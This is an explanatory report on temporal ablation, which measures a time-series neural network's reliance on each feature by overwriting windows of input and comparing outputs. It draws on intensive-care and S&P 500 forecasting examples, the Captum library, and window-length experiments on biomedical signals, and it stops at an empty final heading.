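# Temporal Ablation: Measuring Feature Importance in Time-Series Models by Removing Stretches of Input

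## Explaining a time-series model by removing parts of its input

Temporal ablation estimates how much a trained neural network relies on each variable in a time series. The analyst overwrites a stretch of one variable with uninformative values, runs the network again and measures how much its output changes. A large change is evidence that the network was using that stretch. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field concerned with explaining the outputs of models too complicated to understand by reading their code or weights.

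### Time series and recurrent networks

A time series is a run of measurements in order of time. When it covers several variables at once it is multivariate, and it fits in a table with one row per time step and one column per variable. Machine learning calls these variables features. Here is a small example with made-up values for a patient in intensive care:

| Hour | Heart rate | Lactate | Blood pH |
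| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92 | 1.8 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 95 | 1.8 | 7.37 |
| 3 | 99 | 2.1 | 7.36 |
| 4 | 104 | 2.6 | 7.33 |
| 5 | 108 | 3.3 | 7.31 |
| 6 | 113 | 3.9 | 7.29 |

One such table is called a sample, written $X$. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses $x_{i,t}$ for the value of feature $i$ at time step $t$, so the lactate reading at hour 5 is one cell of $X$. A trained network is a function $f$ that turns $X$ into an output $f(X)$, which can be a forecast, such as a share price a week ahead, or a probability for each of several classes, such as patients who will soon need a ventilator and patients who won't. The input sequence is the set of time steps the network reads for one prediction (six hours here), and a value's lag is the number of steps between it and the end of that sequence.

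Many of these networks are recurrent. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes the time steps in order and keeps a summary of the earlier ones, called the hidden state, which it updates at each step as $h_t = \sigma(W^{In}x_t + W^{Rec}h_{t-1} + b)$, where the $W$s and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Plain RNNs have trouble learning long-range patterns because the training signal tends to shrink or blow up as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) therefore adds gates that control what its memory keeps, takes in and passes on, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with fewer gates. In all three, the reading from hour 1 can affect the output only through the chain of hidden states, so no single weight measures its influence.

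### What an importance score is for

A feature importance score represents how much a model relies on a feature. A doctor might use it to check that a ventilation model responds to blood chemistry and not to a quirk of hospital record-keeping. Freeborough (2022) argued in the dissertation *Investigating explainability methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data* that these scores are appealing in finance partly because they can help show whether a forecasting model has learned patterns that do not exist, since such models overfit easily.

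How fine-grained the score should be depends on the user. Some methods score every cell of the table, and others give one number per feature. *TempShap* (2026) proposes a finer-grained score for forecasting models to address two questions that users ask: when in the input sequence a feature exerts its influence, and how that influence changes as the forecast reaches further ahead. Neither can be answered from one number per feature. Temporal ablation measures each stretch of time separately, so its results show when a feature matters, but averaging them discards that information.

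Scores also differ in how much of the model's behavior they cover. A local explanation addresses one prediction, such as why the model gave a patient a 30% chance of needing a ventilator. A global explanation describes the model's behavior across a whole dataset, including which measurements it generally uses. Lactate, for example, may dominate the prediction for a handful of patients in shock and hardly matter for the rest, giving it high local scores for those few and a modest global score. Averaging local scores over many samples is a common way to get a global score, but it hides such differences between patients.

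### Removing input from a fixed model

The analyst changes part of the input, runs the same trained model on the changed version and compares the two outputs. Suppose the network gives the patient above a 0.30 probability of needing a ventilator. The analyst replaces only the lactate readings for hours 4 to 6 with the average lactate of all patients, and the probability falls to 0.21. The difference of 0.09 is a measure of how much this prediction relied on those three readings.

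The replacement is necessary because most networks cannot run with cells missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, set this out formally. If $S$ is the set of inputs that the analyst keeps, $\bar{S}$ the set to remove and $r$ a set of replacement values, then the simplest stand-in for "the model without $\bar{S}$" is

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}}).$$

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing explanation methods can all be described as removing inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which behavior of the model they measure (such as its output or its error), and how they summarize the many possible removals as a score. These three choices are independent, so two methods with very different names may differ in only one of them. They also connect the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in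 every circumstance but one.

The comparison measures how much the model relies on an input. If the probability falls when lactate is removed, the network was using lactate. This does not show whether high lactate leads to ventilation in actual patients, because a badly trained network can rely heavily on a measurement that has nothing to do with the outcome.

Keeping the model fixed also distinguishes this approach from methods that train a new model without the feature, the best known of which is LOCO ("leave one covariate out"). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that LOCO measures how useful a feature is for training a given type of model, while removal from a fixed model explains the output of a particular trained model. Suppose a patient has two thermometers and a trained network happens to use only the first. Overwriting the first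 thermometer's readings could change the network's output a great deal. A new network trained without those readings would learn to use the second thermometer, so LOCO would correctly report that the first is nearly worthless for training, even though the existing network depends on it.

A third practice, the ablation study, removes parts of the model. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) traces the word's use for technical systems to Newell, who proposed removing components one at a time to see what each contributes. In most deep-learning ablation studies, developers leave out a module before training and report how much worse the trained network does, usually to justify including the module. Fewer studies damage networks after training, in imitation of neuroscience. Hütten and colleagues did this to DETR, a network that finds objects in images. When they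 set half the weights in one of its attention components to zero, the score for how well its boxes fit the objects fell by 39 percentage points, while the same damage to another had almost no effect. This helps explain how DETR works inside, but does not identify which part of a particular image the network was using.

### From grey squares to intensive care

Removing parts of the input to explain a neural network became well known through work on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the network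 predicted "tennis ball". This method, called occlusion, is local because each map of the recorded probabilities applies to a single picture. The same paper also includes an ablation study of the network's layers, an early example of the two methods appearing together.

Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017) applied occlusion to time series in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*. Their data covered 34,148 stays in intensive care and included 29 time-varying vital signs and laboratory values, a few fixed facts such as age, and topics extracted by software from the clinical notes. An LSTM used six hours of this data to predict whether a treatment would begin, end, continue or stay off during a four-hour period starting six hours later. To test a feature, they replaced it with random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured how far the model's AUC fell. AUC is the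 chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their scores are therefore global and measure the effect on accuracy, whereas Zeiler and Fergus measured the effect on the output for one image.

The five most important features for predicting both the start and the end of mechanical ventilation were pH, sodium, lactate, hemoglobin and potassium. "Temporal Ablation" describes this result as sensible, since doctors use all five to judge a patient's stability. The largest drop in AUC from removing a single feature was 0.30, for predicting the end of ventilation.

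The result for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, is harder to interpret. When the model predicted the end of that treatment, no single removal lowered its AUC by more than 0.02. Several features may have carried the same information, so that the model could lose any one of them without much harm. Suresh and colleagues instead linked the small drops to earlier findings that the end of vasopressor treatment is hard to predict. That explanation is less likely, because their LSTM reached an AUC of 0.91 on that task, better than its score for predicting the start.

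Suresh and colleagues replaced a whole feature at once, which gives one score for lactate but doesn't show whether the first hour or the last mattered. Zeiler and Fergus instead moved a small patch across the input. Temporal ablation combines the two methods by moving a patch along the time axis of one feature.

### Removal compared with gradients

The main alternative to removal uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes by a tiny amount, and the simplest score in the survey by Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, is its absolute size, $|\partial f/\partial x_t|$. Gradients and removal can give very different scores. Suppose a model has one input and outputs the smaller of $x$ and 1. At $x = 3$ a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is 0, yet replacing $x$ with 0 takes the output from 1 to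 0. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the replacement value to the actual value and multiplies by the distance. Here this gives $3 \times \frac{1}{3} = 1$, the same answer as removal. The two always agree when there is a single input, but they may differ when there are several. A plain gradient scores every cell in one backward pass through the network, while removal needs a new run for each thing removed; *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) mentions cases that took hours for a single image. Time-series models often have far fewer inputs than image models, and integrated gradients also needs many passes. In the forecasting experiments of *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025), it needed much more computation than feature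 ablation. Removal also works on any model that one can run, whereas *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) had to exclude gradient methods because they do not work on classifiers such as Hydra and MultiRocket.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) says that methods that alter the input are now the dominant approach for time series, but that they have a critical flaw in that the altered input may look like nothing in the training data. In the table above, the heart rate climbs from 92 to 99, sits at the hospital average for two hours and then resumes at 113, which a real patient's heart rate would not do. The network's output for such an out-of-distribution input may mean little, and part of the change in output may come from the input being unusual. *EXCODER* (2026) lists the same weakness and also notes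 that gradient methods can struggle with dependencies over long stretches of time.

### What "temporal ablation" means here

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Ismail and colleagues use "feature occlusion" for overwriting a contiguous region and "feature ablation" for overwriting a feature or a chosen group of features. Suresh and colleagues did essentially the latter but called it occlusion, as does *TIMING* (2025). Covert and colleagues use "feature ablation" for LOCO, which retrains the model, so a reader who sees the term in a paper has to check whether the model was retrained. In *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, Merrick uses the term for replacing a feature's values with random draws from the same feature and averaging the increase in error, a technique many people know as permutation importance. In work on the internals of language models, the survey *Unboxing the Black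 Box* (2025) uses "ablation" alone for switching off internal components by setting them to zero or to their average.

Even the term "temporal ablation" can refer to removing parts of the model rather than parts of its input. In *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features*, Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022) studied a network that recognizes sleep stages from EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. Its first layer consists of filters, short templates of 200 weights that the network compares with the signal. They set 25 neighboring weights to zero, measured the change in the network's accuracy score, restored the weights, then moved along by one weight and repeated the process. This closely resembles sliding a patch along a time series, except that the patch covers part of the network and the EEG recording stays intact.

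Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, use the phrase "temporal ablation" for a less closely related method. They picked out 31 internal components of a language model that respond to dates in general, and inverted their activity. The model then shifted from answers tied to a stated year toward answers relative to the present. "Temporal" here describes what the components respond to, and the method involves no time series.

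In this report, temporal ablation means replacing a stretch of one input feature's values with uninformative ones and measuring how a trained model's output changes, without retraining the model. The replaced stretch is called the window, and it can be as short as one time step. *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (Freeborough and van Zyl, 2022) describes the closest published procedure, an algorithm for recurrent networks that forecast the S&P 500 stock index.

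## The ablation procedure, step by step

Temporal ablation needs a trained network $f$, a sample $x$ with $F$ features, a division of the time axis into $W$ windows, and a rule for choosing replacement values. The analyst then follows these steps:

1. Run the network on the original sample and store the output $f(x)$.
2. Copy the sample, choose a feature $j$ and a window $k$, and overwrite the values of feature $j$ inside that window. Every other cell keeps its original value. Call the altered copy $x^{(j,k)}$.
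3. Run the network on the copy and compute the relative output error, which is the absolute change in output divided by the size of the original output.
4. Go back to the original sample and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next window, until every window of feature $j$ has an error.
5. Average these $W$ errors to get the importance score of feature $j$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other features.

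As a formula,

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=1}^{W}\frac{|f(x^{(j,k)}) - f(x)|}{|f(x)|}.$$

A score of 0.1 means that ablating one window of the feature changed the output by 10% on average. Dividing by the original output can inflate the score when that output is close to zero. Because step 4 starts again from the original sample, the network never runs with two windows missing at once. The analyst can average each feature's score over several samples.

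The procedure requires one run for the original sample and one for each combination of feature and window, so $1 + F \times W$ runs per sample. The intensive-care table above has three features over six hours, so one-hour windows require 19 runs for one patient and 1,900 for a hundred patients. The runs are independent, so a computer can do many in parallel.

### A worked example

Suppose a sample has two features, A and B, with three windows each, and write $a_1$ for the value of A in its first window. All six inputs are 1, the replacement value is 0, and the model is

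$$f = 7 + a_1 + 6a_3 + 2(b_1 + b_2 + b_3).$$

The original output is $7 + 1 + 6 + 6 = 20$. Six more runs give:

| Ablated window | Output | Change in output | Relative output error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| $a_2$ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 14 | 6 | 0.30 |
| $b_1$ | 18 | 2 | 0.10 |
| $b_2$ | 18 | 2 | 0.10 |
| $b_3$ | 18 | 2 | 0.10 |

A's score is $(0.05 + 0 + 0.30)/3 \approx 0.117$ and B's is 0.10. A's score is slightly higher, almost entirely because of its third window.

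In this example, the changes in output equal the coefficients in the formula, so an analyst could work out what the model computes without looking inside it. This is possible only because the model simply adds up its terms. LSTMs and GRUs multiply signals together in their gates, so the effect of ablating one window can depend on what is in the others.

### Sliding the network over one changed value

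The algorithm in *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series* computes the same kind of error differently. The paper's networks read 92 days of data on the S&P 500 and forecast the index's closing price seven days later. The first forecast uses days 1 to 92, the next uses days 2 to 93, and so on. One day's value therefore appears in 92 input sequences, first as the newest value and finally as the oldest. The analyst can change that value once in the series itself, run the network along the series, and use the affected forecasts to measure the value's influence at every lag.

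For example, if the input sequence were only three days long, a change to day 5 would affect the forecasts made from days 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. Day 5 is at lag 0 in the first sequence, lag 1 in the second and lag 2 in the third.

Freeborough sets this out as Algorithm 1. In order, with $w = 92$ for the length of the input sequence and $h = 7$ for the forecast horizon, its lines do the following:

1. Run the network along the whole unaltered series of $l$ days, which gives $l - (w + h)$ forecasts $\hat{y}$. The test series has 299 days (200 test days and the 99 before them), so there are 200 forecasts.
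2. Choose a feature and start an empty list for its errors.
3. For $i = 1, 2, \dots, 108$, replace that feature's value on day $i + 91$ with the mean of its preceding values. The offset of 91 ensures that even the first ablated day has 91 days before it.
4. Run the network along the altered series to get a second set of forecasts, $\hat{y}_{\text{ablated}}$.
5. Compute $e = |\hat{y}_{\text{ablated}} - \hat{y}|/\hat{y}$ for each forecast. The denominator has no absolute-value sign, so a negative forecast would produce a negative error.
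6. Keep errors $i$ to $i + 91$. These belong to the 92 forecasts whose input sequence contains the ablated day, in order from lag 0 to lag 91.
7. When all 108 positions are done, average the errors separately for each lag. This leaves 92 numbers for the feature.
8. Repeat for the other features and return a matrix with one row per lag and one column per feature.

Step 6 works because each forecast starts from a hidden state of zeros. If the network carried its hidden state from one forecast to the next, the ablated value could still affect forecasts after that day had dropped out of the input sequence.

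Freeborough's procedure ends with the matrix, which shows how importance varies with lag. Averaging each column over its 92 lags gives one number per feature, the counterpart of $\text{score}(j)$. This average can be tiny even for a feature that the network uses heavily, if the network uses only the last few days of it. For example, an error of 0.01 at three lags and zero at the other 89 averages to about 0.0003.

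The text gives 108 positions, but the formula in the accompanying diagram, $T - (2w + 2) - h$, gives 106 for a series of $T = 299$ days. The plus sign may be a misprint for a minus, because the text also specifies 91 days before each ablated day and 91 after it, which would leave $299 - 182 - 7 = 110$. The code probably subtracted two full input sequences and the horizon, which does give 108. The choice hardly matters for the results, since an average over 106 positions should be very close to one over 110.

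### How the two versions compare

The general procedure slides the gap along a fixed sample, while Algorithm 1 keeps the gap in place and slides the network over it. The two are nearly equivalent with one-day windows.

For example, both procedures can ablate day 150 in the forecast made from days 100 to 191. Algorithm 1 does this when the network's input window has slid to start at day 100, while the general procedure takes days 100 to 191 as the sample and ablates the 51st step. The altered inputs are identical apart from the replacement value.

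The replacement value differs because Algorithm 1 works on the full series. It can average the 91 days before day 150, including 41 from before this input sequence starts. Someone who has only the sample can average at most the 50 days from 100 to 149, and has no earlier days to average for the sample's first day.

The averaging also differs a little. Algorithm 1 tests every lag with the same 108 ablated days, so if the error is larger at lag 0 than at lag 50, the difference can't come from removing different days. The general procedure, applied to all 200 input sequences, would average 200 errors for each lag, but the set of ablated days would change from lag to lag.

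The two versions need similar amounts of computation. With six features, Algorithm 1 runs along the series 648 times after the first pass, making 129,800 forecasts in total. Only 92 forecasts in each later pass can change, so a program that recomputed just those would make 59,816 in total. The general procedure with one-day windows needs 553 runs per input sequence, or 110,600 for all 200. For small networks, this is manageable on ordinary hardware. Freeborough used a machine with a 4 GB graphics card and ran the GRU and LSTM analyses on the main processor because the card was too small for them.

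The choice between the two versions usually depends on the data. Algorithm 1 requires one continuous series and a network that processes it step by step. A hospital dataset with six hours of data from each of a thousand patients has no such series, so the general procedure is the natural choice.

The general procedure also handles longer windows better. If Algorithm 1 ablated ten days in a row, the sliding network's input would first contain one ablated day, then two, then three, and each error would reflect a different amount of missing data. Freeborough therefore ablated single days, and argued that the error for any longer stretch can be derived from the errors for the days in it. That would be true of the model in the worked example above, where effects add up, but the permutation results below are evidence against it for the GRU in this study.

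### The S&P 500 study

The data are daily records of the S&P 500 from December 2, 1984 to May 28, 2021, a total of 9,197 days excluding weekends. Freeborough says there are five features but lists six: the opening, closing, adjusted closing, highest and lowest prices, and the trading volume. The results cover all six.

The adjusted closing price may duplicate the closing price. For a single company's stock, the adjusted price corrects the closing price for dividends and share splits. An index has no dividends or splits of its own, and data services commonly repeat the closing price in the adjusted column. If that happened here, the networks received the same series twice, and ablating one copy left the other in place.

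Before training, Freeborough removed the long-term trend from the series and rescaled it. The study then compared a plain RNN, an LSTM and a GRU. It measured their accuracy by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides the size of each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value. The "ablation" column below describes where ablating a value noticeably changed the forecasts.

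| Network | Layers | Hidden units per layer | Test error (SMAPE) | Ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 1 | 64 | 1.83 | Alternating bands of higher and lower importance from lag 0 to lag 32 |
| LSTM | 2 | 128 | 1.81 | Mostly lags 0 to 14 |
| GRU | 2 | 128 | 1.81 | Reaches furthest back; most of the unimportant values are at lags 54 to 88 |

*Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series* has the same three test errors. They are presumably percentages, because the dissertation's formula gives values from 0 to 2, and 1.8 on that scale would be close to the worst possible result.

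In all three networks, ablating the three most recent days had the largest effect, and the effect shrank for older days. Freeborough considers this unsurprising because exponential smoothing, a standard statistical forecasting method, also gives the most weight to recent values. Volume mattered less than any other feature at every lag.

Recent days may matter most because the networks learned to do little more than repeat the latest price. The table of test errors doesn't include a naive forecast of this kind for comparison. A network that only repeated the latest price would produce an ablation map with all its importance at lag 0, so the maps can't rule out that the networks were doing something close to this.

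The differences between the networks are harder to interpret. The heatmaps use a logarithmic color scale that spans about 14 units, a factor of more than a million even with natural logarithms, so two regions with clearly different colors may both have almost no effect on the forecast. The caption describes the plotted quantity as a SMAPE difference, while Algorithm 1 computes a relative error, so the maps may not show the algorithm's output. The plain RNN was also smaller than the other two networks, so its differences from them may come from size as well as network type.

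*Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series* concludes that the GRU was best at retaining long-term information and that the RNN showed signs of retaining none. The ablation maps fit the first conclusion better than the second. As Freeborough acknowledges, the RNN relied more on older values than the LSTM did.

Freeborough argues that if the RNN's hidden state carried information forward, neighboring days should have similar importance, but the banding shows that they don't. However, ablating a value 30 days back did change the RNN's forecast, so some trace of that value must have survived 30 updates of the hidden state. The banding may show that the RNN used old values erratically rather than that it lost them.

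### Results from the other three methods

Freeborough also tested the networks with added noise, integrated gradients and permutation.

The noise method changes all the features at one lag, in every forecast, and records the SMAPE between the new and old forecasts. This gives one score per lag but no separate scores for features. Despite its name, the method involves no randomness. Algorithm 2 increases each value by 1%, so a value near zero hardly changes, whereas replacing it with the mean of earlier values could change it a lot.

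This method also attributed nearly all the predictive power to the newest three days. In the GRU, importance rose again at the three oldest days, which fits the ablation map, where the unimportant stretch ends just before them. Freeborough took this to mean that market strength at the start of a financial quarter helps predict later prices. The set-up doesn't support that reading, because the input sequence moves forward one day at a time, so its oldest days rarely coincide with the start of a quarter. The sequence is also longer than a quarter, since 92 days without weekends span more than four months. The rise may instead come from the network, whose hidden state starts at zero and may respond unusually strongly to the first few inputs.

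Integrated gradients gives each value a score with a sign, so it shows whether the value raised or lowered the forecast. Temporal ablation loses this when it takes the absolute value. The signs differed between the networks:

- In the RNN they alternated from day to day, which Freeborough interprets as small corrections up and down.
- In the LSTM all the negative scores fell within the newest 11 days.
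- In the GRU most of them fell within the oldest 12.

Integrated gradients also picked up weaker effects. The LSTM's ablation map showed almost nothing before the last 15 days, but the integrated gradients scores declined smoothly going back in time. Freeborough concluded that the LSTM could retain older information and had learned to discard it. The scores show that older values had some influence, but not that the network would have retained more if that had helped. The suggestion that 92 days was too short for the LSTM to learn long-term patterns also remains untested.

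Freeborough found ablation less sensitive than the other method but easier to understand, because the near-zero areas of the map show which inputs make no practical difference. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both replace a value with the mean of the values before it. If that is a poor replacement, it could distort both results in the same way.

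For the permutation method, Freeborough replaced every value of one feature with randomly chosen earlier values of the same feature, repeated this 300 times for each feature, and converted the resulting errors into percentages. Volume again ranked last, with 1.7% in the RNN and less than 5% in both the LSTM and the GRU. The five price features were almost equal in the LSTM and GRU, ranging from 17.9% to 20.3%. They were less even in the RNN, with 24.1% for the adjusted closing price and 22.2% for the opening price.

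Permuting all the features at once was more informative. In the RNN, the resulting error was about equal to the sum of the errors from permuting each feature separately. In the other two networks it was larger than the sum, with a discrepancy of 2% in the LSTM and 22% in the GRU. Freeborough infers that the GRU uses some features to adjust how it uses others.

This affects the ablation results too, because Algorithm 1 also removes one thing at a time. If the GRU's features interact, their separate ablation errors miss part of what the network does, and there is little reason to assume that the effects of neighboring days add up either. The percentages also miss interactions between features, because Freeborough calculated them by fitting a linear regression to errors from runs with only a single feature permuted.

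Freeborough acknowledges several limits. Someone has to interpret the heatmaps by eye, which may not work for longer inputs or data with many more features. Maps of single forecasts were too noisy to use, so the study reports only averages over many forecasts, which describe the networks' general behavior. The four methods don't share an error measure, which makes them hard to compare, and the measures may mean little to the ordinary users explainable AI is supposed to help. *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series* adds that the approach still needs confirmation on more sophisticated hybrid forecasting systems.

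### Running it with standard software

Freeborough wrote custom scripts for ablation, but most of the general procedure is available ready-made. Captum's *Feature Ablation* describes a function that works on any model written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. By default, the function ablates each cell of the table separately by replacing it with zero, which is an impossible value for blood pH. The user can supply other replacement values and group cells into windows with a mask.

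A mask is a table of the same shape as the sample, filled with whole numbers. The function ablates all the cells that have the same number together. For the intensive-care sample with two-hour windows, the mask would be:

| Hour | Heart rate | Lactate | Blood pH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

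There are nine groups, so the function runs the model ten times. The function can also measure joint effects. If the user gave the lactate and pH cells for hours 5 and 6 the same group number, the function would remove all four cells together.

The source code of Captum shows that the function returns the original output minus the ablated output, with its sign and without dividing by anything. For features A and B above it would return 1, 0, 6 and 2, 2, 2. The remaining steps are up to the user. For one sample and a model that returns one number, they take two more lines:

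```python
diff = FeatureAblation(model).attribute(x, baselines=means, feature_mask=mask)
errors = diff.abs() / model(x).abs()
scores = errors.mean(dim=1)   # average over time
```

The last line is correct only if all the windows have the same length. Every cell in a group receives the score of the whole group, so averaging over cells gives a four-hour window twice the weight of a two-hour one. With unequal windows, the user should average one value from each group instead.

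The function can also process several ablations in one call to the model. With 552 groups and 50 ablations per call, it makes 13 calls instead of 553. The total computation is about the same, but a graphics card usually finishes it much faster in batches.

When the data come in several tables, such as one for vital signs and another for laboratory results, the same masks can produce different scores in different versions of the library. According to the documentation quoted above, the function treats each table separately, even if the same number occurs in the masks of both. Newer Captum source code groups features that share a mask number, even across tables.

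Captum has a separate function, Occlusion, for windows that overlap. The user chooses the size of the window and how far it moves at each step, and needs no mask. A window that spans one column removes one feature at a time, as temporal ablation requires, while one that spans all the columns removes every feature in that stretch. The last window may be shorter than the rest if the steps don't fit the length of the sample exactly.

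When a cell falls inside several windows, Occlusion averages the signed changes in output from all of them. If occluding one window raises the output by 2 and occluding the next lowers it by 2, a cell in both gets a score of 0. Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't recover the lost effect.

*Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) presents an extension of the library for time series that can avoid this problem. The user can pass in a function that the program applies to each change before summing (time_interpret, *Source code for tint.attr.feature_ablation*). If that function is the absolute value, both changes count as 2, so their average is also 2.

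The extension also has a method called TemporalOcclusion, which is easy to confuse with temporal ablation. time_interpret's *Source code for tint.attr.temporal_occlusion* shows that it changes only the last time step. Enguehard describes a companion tool that cuts the sample off at each time step in turn and scores the final step of what remains. Used together, they measure how much each new reading affected the prediction at the moment it arrived. A lactate reading from hour 2 would get a score for its effect on the prediction at hour 2, but not at hour 6.

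Not every forecasting package offers these functions. NeuralForecast uses the same library to explain its forecasts, but Nixtla's tutorial lists only integrated gradients, the input multiplied by its gradient, and an estimate of Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the different orders in which features can be added. NeuralForecast doesn't support integrated gradients for LSTMs and GRUs that run in recurrent mode. Ablation could work for these models because it needs no gradients, but users would have to apply it to the underlying PyTorch model themselves.

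## Choosing the time window and the value that replaces it

By default, Captum ablates one cell at a time and replaces it with zero. An analyst who keeps these defaults has still chosen a window length and a replacement value, and either choice can change which feature scores highest.

### Window length

Neighboring values in a time series often carry much the same information, so ablating a very short window may hardly change the output. Suppose a model's output is the highest lactate reading of the last three hours. The patient in the intensive-care table has readings of 2.6, 3.3 and 3.9 for those hours, so the output is 3.9. With a replacement value of 1.5, ablation gives:

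| Ablated hours | Output | Relative output error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 to 6 | 1.5 | 0.62 |

For the same model and patient, lactate's importance score over all six hours is 0.026 with one-hour windows and 0.31 with three-hour windows. Scores from different window lengths are therefore not comparable.

A very long window can't show when the feature mattered. One six-hour window would also give an error of 0.62 here, but it wouldn't show that the first three hours are irrelevant. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, describe the same problem in a method that cuts the time axis into slices and estimates a Shapley value for each. If one slice covers several peaks, its score can't show which peak the classifier used. They recommend a moderate number of slices. In their experiments, they used one slice for every five time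 steps, up to 30, based on preliminary trials.

### The mime experiments

Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, tested several window lengths on the same networks. Their method, called mime, is very close to temporal ablation. For a signal $x$ of $h$ time steps and a window of $d$ steps that starts after the first $p$, it builds a mask $m_1$ with zeros inside the window and ones elsewhere, and an opposite mask $m_2$. The altered signal is

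$$\hat{x} = x \odot m_1 + o_v m_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $o_v$ is the replacement value. With six hours of data and a window over hours 4 and 5, $m_1 = (1,1,1,0,0,1)$ and $m_2 = (0,0,0,1,1,0)$.

The windows lie end to end, so there are $h/d$ of them, rounded up, and the last one may be shorter. Like temporal ablation, mime overwrites one window at a time, but it measures the change as the mean absolute error (MAE) between the new and original outputs. It sorts the windows by MAE and returns the top few. The published pseudocode numbers the windows from 1 and starts each one at its number times the window length, so code that follows it would never overwrite the first window. The numbering presumably should start at 0.

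Resta and colleagues applied mime to three tasks:

| Dataset | Input signals | Output | Series | Steps per series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBPEDS | ECG, pulse | Blood pressure curve | 10,158 | 1,250 |
| CEBSDB | ECG, breathing | Chest vibrations from the heartbeat | 1,512 | 1,250 |
| PTBDB | ECG | Healthy or diseased | 14,552 | 187 |

The pulse signal comes from a light sensor on the fingertip. The models trained for each task were a GRU, a GRU with convolutional layers, and a baseline network without recurrence.

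On the blood pressure task, the length of the window decided which signal looked more important to the GRU. These are its average errors with zeros as the replacement:

| Window | ECG | Pulse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 steps (0.2 seconds) | 0.619 | 0.522 |
| 75 steps (0.6 seconds) | 1.088 | 1.088 |
| 125 steps (1 second) | 1.425 | 1.544 |

The ECG ranks first with the shortest window and the pulse with the longest. The reported spreads are between 0.12 and 0.25, so neither ranking is secure, but an analyst who had tried only one length would not have known that the order could change. It possibly changes because the pulse is a smooth wave. A gap of 0.2 seconds leaves most of the pulse's shape visible on either side, but can remove an ECG's entire sharp main spike. The errors also grew more slowly than the windows. Making the window five times as long multiplied the ECG's error by only 2.3.

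A short window can also have a long effect. A 25-step gap in the ECG made the GRU's blood pressure curve deviate noticeably for an average of 188 steps, or 1.5 seconds.

Accuracy on the heartbeat data stops falling much once the windows get too long. When zeros replaced the removed values, the GRU's accuracy fell from 99% by 13 percentage points for 25-step windows, 26 for 75-step windows and 28 for 125-step windows, which cover two-thirds of the series. The longest windows therefore left it at 71%. A classifier that labeled every heartbeat "diseased" would do about as well, since 72% of the heartbeats in the dataset are abnormal, so even longer windows can't lower its accuracy much further.

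This floor also weakens the finding that the baseline network, which lost at most 21 points, was the most robust of the three. The baseline's listed test accuracy of 99.18% may be a copying error, because it is identical to the GRU's and well above the baseline's own validation accuracy of 92.58%. If the true figure is near 92%, the baseline also fell to about 71%, and it lost fewer points only because it started lower.

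Resta and colleagues also compared replacing values with zeros and with the dataset mean. They call the difference negligible for the heartbeat classifiers, at 1 to 4 percentage points. For the GRU with 25-step windows, though, the loss was 13 points with zeros and 10 with means, so the measured effect was almost a third larger with zeros.

For the blood pressure networks, they overwrote whole signals and measured the error against the true blood pressure. They report that each of the three networks had the same most important signal whichever replacement value they used. This is true on the test set, but on the validation set the GRU's most important signal depended on the value. With zeros, the error was slightly higher without the ECG than without the pulse (17.42 against 17.32). With means, it was clearly higher without the pulse (18.05 against 16.97).

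The choice of replacement value can also matter on one set of data and not on another. In the chest vibration task, replacing the ECG with zeros raised the baseline network's validation error from 1.32 to 2.42, while replacing it with the mean raised the error only to 1.87. On the test set, the errors were almost identical, at 2.13 with zeros and 2.14 with the mean.

As a check, Resta and colleagues compared mime with integrated gradients on the baseline heartbeat classifier. The two methods chose the same window or adjacent windows as the most important for 68% of the signals. How good that is depends on the window length, because two random picks would be the same or adjacent 34% of the time with eight 25-step windows and 63% of the time with four 50-step windows. They leave an algorithm for choosing the length from the data to future work.

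### Overlapping windows

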